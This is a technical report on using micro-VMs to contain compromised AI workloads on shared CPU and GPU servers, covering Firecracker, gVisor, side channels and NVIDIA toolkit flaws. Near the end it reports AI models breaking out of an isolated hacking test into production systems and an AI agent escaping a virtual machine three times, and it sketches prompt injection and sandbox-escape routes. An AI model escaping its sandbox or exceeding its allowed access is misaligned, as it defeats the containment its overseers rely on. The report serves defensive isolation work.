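# Micro-virtualisation and the containment of compromised AI tasks on CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators

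## AI tasks on shared machines and how an attacker spreads between them

Micro-virtualisation runs each piece of work in its own very small virtual machine (micro-VM), a computer made in software with its own operating system. It aims to stop an attacker who has taken over one piece of work from reaching the others on the same physical machine. Cloud companies first used the technique for short web functions that many customers run side by side, and they now sell it for AI as well. In June 2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud business, launched a service that puts each user session in a separate micro-VM. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) reports that in November AWS offered the same separation for ordinary container jobs, though these micro-VMs cannot take direct control of a GPU.

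Accelerators are processors built for AI arithmetic. The most common are GPUs (graphics processing units), which most large AI workloads depend on. One NVIDIA H100 GPU costs $30,000 to $40,000, according to slides from a March 2026 talk at the SoCal Linux Expo. Leaving a GPU idle is therefore expensive, so operators fill their machines with work from several customers at once. A task is one unit of this work under one owner: a training job, an inference server (which answers requests with a finished model), or a session in which an AI agent writes and runs code. A tenant is a person or organisation whose tasks share machines with tasks from others who do not trust it.

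### One request through a shared machine

A question typed into a chatbot first reaches a gateway, a server that checks incoming requests and routes them to a machine with the right model. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Guo and Tomlinson (2026) call the gateway a critical security chokepoint. Requests for many tenants' models may pass through the same gateway.

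A process, which is a running program with its own memory, receives the text on the chosen machine and splits it into tokens, the numbered fragments of words that a language model works on. The process cannot operate the hardware directly, so it calls the kernel to open a file, use the network or get more memory. The kernel is the core of the operating system, runs with full privileges and controls every other program on the machine. Tasks that run as ordinary processes on the same host, the physical machine with its own operating system, share its kernel, main memory, CPU cores and caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data.

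The process next reaches the accelerator through a driver, the software that operates one kind of device. Much of a GPU driver runs inside the kernel, so a flaw in it can put every task on the host at risk. The driver gives the GPU the tokens' addresses in main memory, and the GPU fetches them by direct memory access (DMA), in which the device reads and writes main memory without the CPU copying the data. DMA saves time, but a device given the wrong addresses could read another task's data. A separate piece of hardware, the IOMMU, translates and checks the addresses the device uses.

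The accelerator's own memory holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and a cache of intermediate results for the conversation so far. Tasks running on the same GPU share its memory, some of its caches and often its arithmetic units, depending on how the operator divides it. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if the GPU's memory is not properly cleared when one task ends, the next tenant may find remnants of the earlier task's data there.

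Many models are too large for a single accelerator, so they are split across several, which exchange partial results over a fabric, the fast links that join accelerators. Within a rack the fabric is NVLink, according to Guo and Tomlinson, and between racks it is InfiniBand or a similar network. Tasks on the same cluster may share switches and cables even if they run on different machines. They also share storage. The server loads its weights from there when it starts, may fetch documents to support an answer, and writes its logs back. Often the only barrier between one tenant's files and another's is credentials, the keys and tokens that a program presents to prove what it may open.

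Shared hardware can leak information even when every one of these access checks works. A program that times its own memory reads can tell when a neighbouring program has pushed its data out of a shared cache, and from many such timings it can sometimes work out what the neighbour was doing. This is called a side channel, in which the victim unknowingly leaks information through timing or contention. In a covert channel, two parties use the same effects to communicate deliberately. For instance, a compromised task can pass stolen data to an accomplice by alternately loading and idling a unit they share. The most thorough remedy is to stop sharing the affected part. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes such a rule for CPUs, under which customers' virtual machines never share the innermost caches or run on the same CPU core complex at the same time. Applying a similar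 rule to a GPU means giving up some of the sharing that made the GPU affordable.

### Containers, virtual machines and micro-VMs

AI tasks usually run in containers. A container is a group of processes with its own view of files and network, so from inside it looks like a separate computer. But it still uses the host's kernel, and an attacker who finds an exploitable flaw in that kernel can gain control of the host. Security engineers call this an escape, a term that covers any route by which someone inside a container or virtual machine gains control of the host or of another task.

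A virtual machine has its own kernel. The system running inside it is called the guest, and two pieces of host software sit between the guest and the hardware. The hypervisor is the privileged one and uses CPU features to keep virtual machines apart. The virtual machine monitor (VMM) is a host program that sets up one virtual machine and emulates its devices, such as a disk and a network card, in software. QEMU is a long-established VMM that emulates a very large range of devices, most of which an AI task never uses.

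A micro-VM is a virtual machine cut down to what its task needs. It keeps its own kernel, has very few emulated devices, starts fast and uses little memory. Firecracker, an open-source virtual machine monitor (VMM), emulates five devices, and its developers say each machine starts in under 125 milliseconds with a memory overhead below 5 MiB. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* offers micro-VMs built with Kata Containers and Cloud Hypervisor, each running a full Linux kernel. In both designs, an attacker who compromises the guest's kernel controls only that guest, and needs a further flaw in the hypervisor, the VMM or the hardware to reach the host.

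### A server with eight GPUs and four tenants

In a hypothetical but typical example, a cloud operator rents one machine to four tenants. The machine has two CPUs and eight GPUs, numbered 0 to 7 and joined by NVLink.

| Tenant | Task | GPUs | What it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Training job | 0 to 3 | Private training data, saved copies of the model |
| B | Inference server for B's own model | 4 to 6 | Valuable weights, users' questions |
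| C | Inference server for a model from a public website | Part of 7 | Little of value to an outsider |
| D | Coding agent with a small model of its own | Rest of 7 | Source code, access tokens |

An engineer working for tenant C downloads a popular-looking model file in which its publisher has hidden a program. When C's server loads the file, the program runs and gives the attacker control of C's task. C has little worth stealing, but the other three tenants, none of whom made a mistake, have more.

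### How an attacker takes the first task

A model file saved with pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects, can run an attacker's code when it is loaded, before anyone queries the model. Pickle stores an object as a list of instructions for a small interpreter, and some of those instructions import a Python function and call it. Libraries rely on these instructions to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can use them to run arbitrary commands.

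In March 2025, about 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle model, and 21% offered nothing else, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025). Hugging Face is the largest public site for sharing models, and researchers had already found files there that stole credentials or opened a connection back to the attacker. The safer ways of loading models are incomplete. The SafeTensors format stores only the weights, but many publishers who adopt it keep the old pickle file beside the new one. PyTorch, the main framework for building models, has a restricted loader that permits only a short list of functions. It refused at least one model in 15.4% of a sample of 1,426 pickle-only repositories, and some library maintainers switch it off for that reason. Scanners that search for known dangerous functions missed two test models that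 the *PickleBall* team built to evade them.

Their own tool derives a separate list of permitted functions for each library. In their test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. This is a good result, but about a fifth of the legitimate models still cannot be used without some other arrangement. An attacker could also try to do harm using only the permitted functions. Work on the problem was continuing in October 2026, when *DITTO* (2026) presented another scanner, for users who download an unverified pickle model from a public hub and load it with an ordinary framework.

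Software packages give attackers a similar way in. Guo and Tomlinson cite a December 2022 attack on PyTorch users, in which the malicious code arrived in torchtriton, an add-on package that PyTorch needed. A malicious tenant has an easier way in, because anyone who rents space on the server may run code there from the start.

AI agents add two more routes. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page or a document, and the agent follows them as if its user had written them. If the agent can run code, those instructions can become commands on the server. AWS designs one of its agent sandboxes for tool calls that result from prompt injection, as well as for scripts that users upload and shell commands that models write. An agent can also attack without a hostile outsider. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models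 had broken out of an isolated test of their hacking ability and into Hugging Face's production systems. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous agents among a data centre's "insiders", alongside employees and contractors.

### Where the attacker goes next

Lateral movement is an attacker's spread from the first compromised task to other tasks, machines or accounts. The blast radius is everything the attacker can read, change or stop after compromising that first task. For tenant C, the blast radius includes at least C's own model, data and credentials.

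The host's kernel is the most valuable target on the machine, because whoever controls it can read main memory and the files of every container. If C's task runs in a container and the attacker finds a kernel flaw, all four tenants are exposed at once. The SoCal Linux Expo slides describe this case, with one tenant escaping a container and taking a neighbour's model weights from the host's memory. On the example server those would be B's weights, and a complete copy would let the thief run B's model without paying for its training. The attacker might also target a neighbour directly, most plausibly D, whose task runs on the same GPU.

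An attacker with the right credentials can spread without exploiting a kernel flaw. A token left in C's environment may open a storage system or an account on another machine, and a stolen token works just as well from outside the server. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes such a case, the July intrusion into the company's systems. A malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the code that processes datasets to run commands on one worker. The intruder then took control of the machine the worker ran on (the node), collected cloud and cluster credentials there, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

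Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and no sign of tampering with its public models. The July account does not describe how the company had isolated the worker, so the case is not evidence for or against micro-VMs in particular. It is still good evidence of how fast an attack can spread and in what order. The intruder took credentials from the node and used them to reach machines that had never handled the dataset.

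### NIST's draft on AI data centres

NIST SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, covers these dangers across a whole data centre. NIST published this initial public draft on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September, so the text may change. Its recommendations are basic and precede any detailed guideline. According to the draft, there are no established standards for AI data centre security yet.

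For virtual environments, the draft warns of "breakout attacks" from both containers and virtual machines, which reach the host or adjacent memory. It also lists hypervisor flaws, side channels, and attacks through the surrounding virtual networks and management interfaces. Guo and Tomlinson do not estimate how often any of these attacks succeeds or rank containers against micro-VMs. Their list is useful mainly for its breadth, because several of the attacks do not require breaking out of the virtual machine.

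The draft also covers fractional sharing, in which a scheduler gives tasks parts of an accelerator to keep it busy, as the operator does with GPU 7. The risks it lists for such shared infrastructure include data leaking between tenants, side channels, neighbours that use up a common resource, and deliberate attacks through power or heat.

Its third concern is a three-sided "Trust Dilemma". Users need their data kept private, model owners need their weights protected from theft and sabotage, and operators need the data centre protected from hostile code that tenants bring in. A micro-VM helps the operator against C's attacker, which in turn helps A, B and D, but it doesn't protect B from the operator, who runs the hypervisor and can normally read every guest's memory. For that problem, Guo and Tomlinson point to confidential computing, which uses hardware encryption and access control to keep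 a running task's data from the host's own software.

### What a micro-VM is for

Red Hat, a maker of Linux software, wrote in a July 2025 article that if someone exploits a flaw in the environment of an AI model running in a micro-VM, the damage stays inside that micro-VM and the attacker cannot move to the host or to other models. This is a vendor's design goal rather than a measured result, and the tool in question mainly supported models running on a CPU at the time. The goal is reasonable. It rests on the assumption that some task will be compromised, which is also the premise of "zero trust", the approach Guo and Tomlinson recommend, in which the system checks that every request is authorised, even if it comes from inside the network.

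A micro-VM does not prevent the first compromise. The program in C's model file runs inside it exactly as it would anywhere else, and can still read C's data, falsify C's answers and use C's share of the GPU. Cloudflare's *Sandbox security* tells customers to assume that hostile code will use everything within its reach, including the files, credentials and network access they supply. Anthropic's *Security model* makes customers who host their own agent sandboxes separately responsible for limiting outgoing network traffic. If the operator gives all four tenants the same storage key, the attacker in C's task can download B's weights over the network even though the micro-VM is working as designed.

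## How a micro-VM confines code on the CPU

When the program hidden in tenant C's model file runs inside a micro-VM, its instructions run directly on the host's CPU. The CPU itself keeps them away from the host's memory and devices, using hardware features called VT-x on Intel chips and AMD-V on AMD chips. Software doesn't inspect each instruction, because that would be far too slow. On Linux hosts, a hypervisor in the host's kernel, KVM, controls these hardware features.

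### Guest mode and exits

A CPU normally has two main levels of privilege. The kernel runs in kernel mode, where it can operate devices and change the tables that govern memory, while programs run in user mode, which allows neither. Hardware virtualisation adds a guest mode with its own copies of both levels, as Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues explain in *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms* (2023). A guest's kernel can therefore have full privileges over the guest and none over the host.

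The host runs a virtual machine as a single process and each of its virtual CPUs as a thread of that process. The thread calls KVM to run the guest. KVM loads the guest's saved register values and switches the CPU into guest mode, where the guest runs at close to the speed of an ordinary program. When C's inference server opens a file, it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The guest's own kernel handles the call without involving the host's kernel.

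The CPU leaves guest mode on certain events, such as an interrupt from the host's timer or an attempt to use memory the guest does not have. Some instructions also cause an exit. For example, the instruction that reports the processor's features causes one so that the hypervisor can supply its own answer. At each exit the CPU saves the guest's registers, restores the host's, and jumps to a fixed entry point in KVM. KVM handles most exits itself and passes those that involve input or output to the VMM. The guest then resumes.

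An attacker who controls the guest can cause exits at will but cannot choose which host code runs next. They do control much of the data that this code reads, such as register values and device requests. Unless the hardware is at fault, an escape requires a bug in how KVM or the VMM handles that data.

### One memory access through two page tables

Programs use virtual addresses, and the CPU looks up the matching physical address in a page table. Memory is divided into pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, and the table has one entry per page. A virtual machine needs two such tables. The guest's kernel keeps the first, which maps a program's addresses to what the guest treats as physical addresses. The second maps the guest's physical addresses to the machine's real memory, and KVM keeps it in host memory that the guest cannot reach. This second step is called second-level address translation, which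 Intel implements as Extended Page Tables and AMD as nested page tables.

The arithmetic is easier with invented pages of 100 bytes, so that address 742 is byte 42 of page 7. Suppose C's server reads address 742:

| Table | Who can change it | Entry | Effect on the address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest page table | C's guest kernel | Page 7 leads to guest page 3 | 742 becomes 342 |
| Second-level table for C | KVM | Guest page 3 leads to host page 58 | 342 becomes 5842 |

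The CPU then reads the byte at host address 5842. Tenant D's virtual machine has its own second-level table, which maps guest page 3 to host page 91, so the same guest address, 342, translates to host address 9142 for D.

Suppose the attacker has taken over C's guest kernel and wants D's data on host page 91. They can rewrite the first table so that page 7 leads to page 91. But the CPU treats 91 as a guest page number and looks it up in C's second-level table. C's virtual machine has only ten pages, numbered 0 to 9, so the CPU finds no entry and exits to KVM. The CPU puts any number the attacker writes through the second table. The first table is itself in guest memory, so the CPU also has to translate that table's location before it can read an entry. With four levels in each table, a lookup from scratch can take 24 memory reads, so the CPU caches finished translations.

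A missing entry is often harmless. When the guest first uses a page, the host may not yet have supplied memory for it. KVM then finds a free host page, adds the entry and resumes the guest. This lets an operator promise guests more memory in total than the machine has. But the second-level table controls only the CPU's reads and writes. An IOMMU must do the equivalent check for a physical device that uses DMA.

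### Disks and network cards made in software

Some guest addresses have no memory behind them because they belong to an emulated device. Most micro-VMs use virtio, an open standard for such devices. Virtio is paravirtual, which means the guest uses a driver written for virtual machines, so the VMM does not have to imitate a real disk controller.

To write a log entry to disk, C's driver puts a request in a queue in the guest's memory, giving the address and length of the data. It then writes to the device's notification address. This makes the CPU exit the guest, and KVM alerts the VMM. The VMM reads the request, checks that the data lies within the guest's memory, and makes a host system call to write the data to the file that serves as the guest's disk. Finally, it marks the request as finished, and KVM raises an interrupt in the guest. One notification can cover many requests, which reduces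 the number of exits.

The VMM has to treat every request as hostile, because a compromised guest kernel may have written it. The June 2026 release notes for Firecracker 1.16 describe two mistakes of this general kind. A guest could craft its requests for random numbers to make Firecracker allocate more host memory than the guest had provided, so the developers capped each request at 64 KiB. Firecracker also sometimes failed to notify KVM when an operator removed memory from a running guest, so the guest could keep access to memory that Firecracker had recorded as free. In the example above, this would leave an entry for host page 58 in C's table after the page was due to be reassigned.

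### What Firecracker keeps and leaves out

Agache, Brooker and colleagues at AWS described the design of Firecracker in 2020. Lambda, AWS's cloud function service, originally ran each function in a container and each customer in a separate virtual machine. Containers forced a choice between security and compatibility, and workloads did not fit efficiently into virtual machines of fixed size. AWS therefore built Firecracker, which keeps KVM but replaces QEMU, and began moving Lambda customers to it in 2018.

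Firecracker's developers began with crosvm, the VMM of Google's Chrome OS, and mostly removed code, including the USB and GPU drivers. The 2020 version emulates a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of an old keyboard controller, the last in fewer than 50 lines. It has no BIOS, sound or video, cannot move a running machine to another host, and cannot boot Windows without significant changes. Guests get a block-based disk and no direct access to host directories, because filesystem code is large and complex and the developers wanted to keep guests away from the host's filesystem code. Limits on each disk and network card stop a busy or malicious guest from using up the host's capacity.

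Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. QEMU had more than 1.4 million lines and over 40 emulated devices. Both run on top of KVM, which adds another 120,000 lines that Firecracker's developers did not reduce.

Firecracker has since gained features, and with them more code that reads data from guests. Version 1.13, released in 2025, added optional support for PCI, the standard way to attach devices to a computer. Version 1.14 followed that December with persistent-memory devices and the ability to add memory to a running guest. Version 1.16 includes a preview of adding and removing PCI devices while the guest runs. NVD's *CVE-2026-5747 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in the new PCI code that might let a guest's administrator run code on the host. An operator who leaves PCI switched off does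 not expose that code.

The "micro" in micro-VM refers to this small VMM. *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine*, from the micro-VM vendor Unikraft, points out that a 10 GB Ubuntu system started under Firecracker can still be called a micro-VM. The hardware boundary is the same as for any other KVM virtual machine.

### The jailer and the system-call filter

Each micro-VM has its own Firecracker process on the host. According to Browserbase's *what is firecracker*, one thread in this process takes the operator's commands, another emulates devices, and each virtual CPU has its own thread. An attacker who exploits a flaw in device emulation escapes the virtual machine and gains control of the process, but the process runs in user mode and Firecracker's designers gave it very few privileges.

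A companion program, the jailer, sets up the restrictions before the guest starts. It confines the process to a directory that holds little more than the Firecracker program and the guest's own disk file, gives it a separate view of processes and networks, and drops its administrator privileges. It also applies a filter through seccomp, a Linux feature that blocks all system calls except those on a list. In 2020 the list allowed 24 system calls, with limits on their arguments, and 30 device-control commands, 22 of which KVM needed. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), a notice about a flaw in the jailer, describes the jailer as a second line of defence in case someone breaks out of the micro-VM.

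Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, measured how much of the host's kernel several sandboxes for AI-written code actually use. They ran a trivial command 100 times in each, then a Python program that loads two large data libraries, and counted the different system calls that reached the host:

| Sandbox engine | Trivial command | Python program | System calls the filter allows |
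|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Hypervisor (micro-VM) | 5 | 8 | Filter present, size unknown |
| Firecracker (micro-VM) | 13 | 13 | 55 |
| libkrun (micro-VM) | 22 | 25 | No filter |
| gVisor | 33 | 41 | 84 |
| runc (ordinary container) | 57 | 62 | No filter |

Firecracker's figure does not change with the workload, as expected when the guest's kernel handles the program's system calls. However, its filter now permits about twice as many system calls as it did in 2020. Because libkrun has no filter, an attacker who took over that VMM could try every system call the host's kernel offers. The figures describe particular products in their default settings, and operators can add the filter that runc lacks by default. Andronchik and Lokhmakov assumed a single owner running untrusted code, so their tests do not cover tenants who attack each other or leaks through shared hardware.

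### Starting from a snapshot

Firecracker can start a micro-VM without booting it. It can save a running guest's memory, registers and device state to a file, then create any number of new guests from that file. *Seven Years of Firecracker* (Brooker, 2025) describes how an AWS database service uses these clones. The clones share unchanged memory pages. When a clone writes to a shared page, it first gets a private copy, so no guest can alter another's memory.

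A computer generates encryption keys and session tokens from a hidden random state. Guests cloned from the same snapshot start with identical copies of that state, so two of them could produce the same secret key. To prevent this, a guest can be told that it is a copy, so that its kernel mixes in fresh randomness. Firecracker has a device for this purpose, but according to the 1.16 release notes, guests with Linux kernels older than 6.10 could not use it properly because Firecracker had given the device an identifier those kernels did not recognise.

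Agent services depend heavily on this method. Brooker writes that AWS found Lambda's use of one environment per function too coarse for agents, because one agent works for many customers. AgentCore, the company's service for running agents, therefore gives each session its own micro-VM and destroys it when the session ends. Sessions last from milliseconds to eight hours. Nothing that one session leaves in memory can affect the next unless the developer stores it elsewhere.

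Lambda MicroVMs, which AWS launched in June 2026, offers the same separation to developers who run code from users or AI models. According to AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control*, the developer uploads a program and instructions for installing it. AWS builds the environment, starts the program and takes a Firecracker snapshot, and every later session resumes from that snapshot. An idle session can be saved to storage with its memory intact and resume at the next request. Each session runs on ARM processors and can use up to 16 virtual CPUs and 32 GB of memory for up to eight hours. Because of the cloning problem, AWS warns that programs which generate unique values or open connections during start-up may need extra code.

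### gVisor's kernel in user space

gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, protects the host's kernel without giving each task a Linux kernel of its own. Its core is the Sentry, a program that runs in user mode and does the work of a kernel for one sandbox. gVisor's developers wrote it from scratch in Go, another language that prevents many memory errors, with its own versions of Linux's system calls, memory management, filesystems and networking.

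When a program in the sandbox makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and the Sentry handles it. If the program requests its process ID, the Sentry looks it up in its own table and makes no host system call. If the program tries to read from another program in the same sandbox and no data has arrived yet, the Sentry may have to call the host's kernel to put a thread to sleep. The Sentry makes this call itself and never forwards the program's original call. A slightly more privileged helper process called the Gofer opens files and passes them to the Sentry.

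gVisor can intercept calls in two ways. By default the host's kernel catches each call through seccomp and hands it over. This works even inside a rented virtual machine that offers no virtualisation features of its own. The alternative uses KVM and guest mode to separate memory and catch calls, but still emulates no devices.

### What an attacker must defeat

| Sandbox | What answers the task's system calls | Code between the attacker and control of the host |
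|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Host's kernel | The host's kernel, through any system call the container may use |
| gVisor | Sentry | The Sentry, then the host's kernel through the Sentry's filter |
| Firecracker micro-VM | Guest's kernel | Either KVM alone, or the VMM and then the host's kernel through the jailer's filter |
| Full QEMU virtual machine | Guest's kernel | Either KVM alone, or QEMU and then whatever restrictions the operator has put around it |

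The last column omits the guest's kernel because Firecracker's designers assume the attacker already controls it. In practice, the attacker may have to compromise the kernel first, because an unprivileged program cannot reach most flaws in device emulation.

Containers provide the weakest isolation because their system-call filters are hard to tighten. A very simple Linux program needs 15 different system calls, but the Firecracker paper cites a finding that a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. An operator who blocks more calls breaks customers' software.

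gVisor's developers argue that an attacker needs two separate flaws, in two kernels with no code in common, and that a virtual machine typically has a full Linux kernel inside it, written in a language prone to memory errors. They add that a virtual machine has to reserve resources and boot that kernel, while a gVisor sandbox can take and return memory as it runs. gVisor's *Security Model* also warns against treating virtualisation hardware as proof of safety. Code that emulates devices inside the host's kernel can be more complicated than a simple system call, and many VMMs run without a sandbox around them. The second criticism fits libkrun as Andronchik and Lokhmakov found it. It does not fit Firecracker with its jailer.

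The main argument for micro-VMs is that a guest can use every feature of a real Linux kernel without exposing more of the host. A program in gVisor can use only the features that the Sentry's developers have reimplemented. A micro-VM's host interface is also narrower. Firecracker's designers cite research in which only 3% of kernel bugs were in frequently used code, and in their experience a VMM mostly uses that same code. The few host functions that a compromised VMM can still call are therefore probably among the better-tested ones.

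System call counts alone don't show whether a micro-VM or gVisor isolates code better, because a micro-VM's guest also exercises KVM's 120,000 lines of code through VM exits, which gVisor avoids in its default mode. Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to rank the products overall. For tasks that run arbitrary software, such as a coding agent that installs packages while it works, the micro-VM is the better default because it is compatible with more software. gVisor is more practical on a host without virtualisation features. Both are much stronger than a plain container, which code can escape through a single flaw.

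### What neighbouring micro-VMs still share

The second-level table controls which memory a guest can address, but guests on one host still share hardware. All the cores of a CPU typically share its largest cache, and guests share the memory chips. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of a chip so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which may belong to another guest. The VMMs also run on a single host kernel, whose scheduler, memory manager and network code serve every tenant. AWS advertises Lambda MicroVMs as having "no shared resources between users", which can be true of guest kernels and private memory, but not of the hardware when two sessions run on one server.

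The closest sharing happens within a core. Many CPUs can use simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which Intel calls Hyper-Threading, to run two threads on one core at once. The threads share the innermost caches, the circuits that predict what a program will do next, and the small buffers that hold data on its way in and out.

Those predictions are the source of the best-known leaks. To save time, a CPU carries out likely instructions before it knows whether they are needed or allowed. If the prediction was wrong, the CPU discards the results, but traces remain in the cache. An attacker who can steer the prediction can then time their own memory reads to work out which value the CPU briefly handled. Spectre attacks manipulate the predictors so that a victim's program exposes its own data. A related family of attacks, microarchitectural data sampling (MDS), reads data left in the CPU's internal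 buffers by whichever program used the core last, so address translation does not protect it.

L1 Terminal Fault, a flaw Intel disclosed in 2018, defeated the second-level table more directly. Affected chips could briefly treat a number in the guest's page table as a real host address. In the earlier example, the attacker's entry for page 91 would then have led to D's data if that data was in the core's innermost cache.

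Sharing unchanged pages between clones brings a smaller risk. An attacker can time a read of a shared page to learn whether a neighbour has used it recently. AWS therefore advises against sharing files between guests on Firecracker hosts. An operator can keep the memory savings and avoid most of the danger by sharing pages only among clones that serve the same tenant.

### Tests of side channels under Firecracker

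Firecracker's designers included such leaks among the threats it should withstand. Weissman and colleagues tested this by running published demonstration attacks both directly on a server and inside Firecracker. The server had an Intel Xeon of the Skylake generation, and they tried Firecracker 1.0 and 1.4, with the same results. For Spectre they switched on the protections AWS recommended at the time, then ran attacker and victim in separate micro-VMs:

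| What the attack misleads | Two threads of one core | Taking turns on one thread |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of whether a branch is taken (Spectre-PHT) | Leaked in one of two variants | Leaked in both variants |
| Prediction of where a jump leads (Spectre-BTB) | Leaked in one of two variants | No leak |
| Prediction of where a function returns (Spectre-RSB) | No leak | No leak |

The right-hand column represents a host with SMT turned off. Turning SMT off stopped one attack family but not Spectre-PHT, because two guests that take turns on a core still share its branch predictor.

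In the MDS tests, turning off SMT stopped most of the attacks. However, a variant of the Medusa attack still leaked data between two micro-VMs, though not between two ordinary processes on the same server. Weissman and colleagues think the extra layer of address translation is probably the cause. This variant was stopped only by a protection in the host's kernel that AWS's recommended settings did not mention. Most Linux distributions turn that protection on by default, so many hosts would have had it.

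These results are good evidence that Firecracker adds almost nothing against this kind of leak, but weaker evidence that a tenant could steal a neighbour's model weights. The victims were demonstration programs written to leak, the processor was an old design, and the researchers turned off the randomisation of memory addresses to make the Spectre tests between machines easier. AWS replied that additional measures protected its own services. It agreed that Firecracker protects against such leaks only when combined with processor updates and secure operating systems, and planned to revise its recommendations. Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2025) kept both main findings in the published version, *Microarchitectural Security of Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms*.

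CPU speed can leak information too. A processor changes its clock frequency with its workload, and someone who can observe those changes may be able to recognise which program is running, though this is much less damaging than reading the program's memory. *Dynamic Frequency-Based Fingerprinting Attacks against Modern Sandbox Environments* (2024) found Firecracker still vulnerable to such attacks. Firecracker's designers had written in 2020 that it does not address leaks through power and temperature, and that operators must deal with them elsewhere. gVisor is no better protected, and its developers say that Spectre-style attacks need a remedy in the host's kernel or the hardware.

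### Why operators keep two tenants off one core

Operators of shared hosts have good reason to turn off SMT, or at least to prevent two tenants from using one core at the same time. Flatcar, a Linux distribution for containers, warns users that software alone cannot fully fix L1 Terminal Fault and MDS on affected Intel chips while SMT is on. It still leaves SMT on by default because turning it off can slow a machine considerably. AWS turns SMT off on its Lambda hosts.

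Tenants may then still take turns on a core, and the host's kernel has to clear the buffers and predictors at each switch. The Spectre-PHT result shows that this clearing can be incomplete. A stricter rule gives each tenant whole cores for as long as its virtual machine exists. The server in the example has only four long-running tenants, so its operator would lose little by following that rule. A Lambda host cannot follow it, because it runs hundreds or thousands of micro-VMs, far more than it has cores. Much of its profit also comes from giving an idle guest's processor time to another guest.

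## How the CPU boundary has failed and what limits the damage

Side channels usually leak data a little at a time, but a flaw in the software that starts a container can give an attacker control of the whole host at once. Researchers found such a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit in 2025.

### A container flaw that exposed the host

The toolkit connects containers to GPUs. A container starts from an image, a package of files and settings that its owner supplies. The GPU driver belongs to the host, so the toolkit makes it available to each new container through hooks, small programs that run at fixed points in a container's life. One hook ran on the host as root, the account with full administrator rights, yet it accepted settings from the image. Anyone who could supply an image could make the hook run their own code. *NVIDIAScape*, from the cloud security company Wiz, whose researchers found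 the flaw (CVE-2025-23266), traces it to this misplaced trust rather than to memory corruption.

A malicious tenant on the example server could have exploited the flaw just by starting a container, then used the host's root account to copy B's weights or alter A's training data.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw critical, with a score of 9.0 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. Wiz's researchers demonstrated it in May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking competition, and earned $30,000, as SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking* reports. NVIDIA published its security bulletin two months later. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes the flaw, and operators who couldn't update at once could switch off the faulty hook. The toolkit can also be installed through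 NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which manages GPU software across a cluster. Wiz lists GPU Operator 25.3.1 as vulnerable, while AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* lists it as the fix, so anyone who installs the toolkit this way had good reason to check the toolkit's own version number.

Wiz estimated that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments, according to TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk*. That figure is a better measure of how widely operators had installed the toolkit than of how many tenants were in danger. Wiz considers the risk greatest in AI services that let customers run their own containers on shared GPUs. A company with no outside tenants could still be compromised if an engineer ran a malicious public image, even on a machine kept off the internet, because the attack arrives inside the image.

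The toolkit has had similar flaws before and since. In 2024 Wiz reported one, CVE-2024-0132, that also let a malicious image take over the host and affected more than 35% of cloud environments. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) describes another from July 2026, with a severity score of 8.5, in which an attacker exploits the gap between the toolkit checking something and using it. Three serious flaws in one component in three years support Wiz's advice to add at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation, although Wiz sells cloud security and has a commercial interest in warning about containers.

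### What a micro-VM would have contained

If tenant C's container had run in a micro-VM with direct control of a GPU, the driver and the toolkit, including its faulty hook, would have run inside C's guest. The attacker would still have become root, but only in that guest. They could have read everything C kept there and taken over any other container in it, but they would have needed a second flaw to reach B's weights on the host.

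This depends on where the operator runs the toolkit. If a privileged program on the host still processes C's image before the micro-VM starts, the same kind of mistake can let the attacker take over the host without breaking out of the guest.

### Virtual machines and capable agents

Some attackers can now find that second flaw quickly. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (August 2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that an AI agent using the model GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from an ordinary QEMU/KVM virtual machine three times.

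Trail of Bits concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can no longer contain such an agent because the virtual machine's attack surface (the code that hostile input can reach) is too large. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quoted this conclusion and added more bluntly, "It won't work". He added no test of his own, so both conclusions rest on the same experiment.

The experiment used a general-purpose virtual machine on a developer's own computer, with an older Linux release chosen for its stability. A hardened micro-VM service has far fewer emulated devices and restricts the VMM process with a jailer or something similar. Trail of Bits also ran the agent against Firecracker. The agent did not escape, but it could crash the host using flaws that newer software had already fixed. This was one trial, and Trail of Bits thinks more time might have changed the result.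 It does not mention whether it used Firecracker's jailer. The result is still encouraging for anyone worried about stolen weights, but less so for a tenant who needs their task to keep running, because a crash stops every task on the machine.

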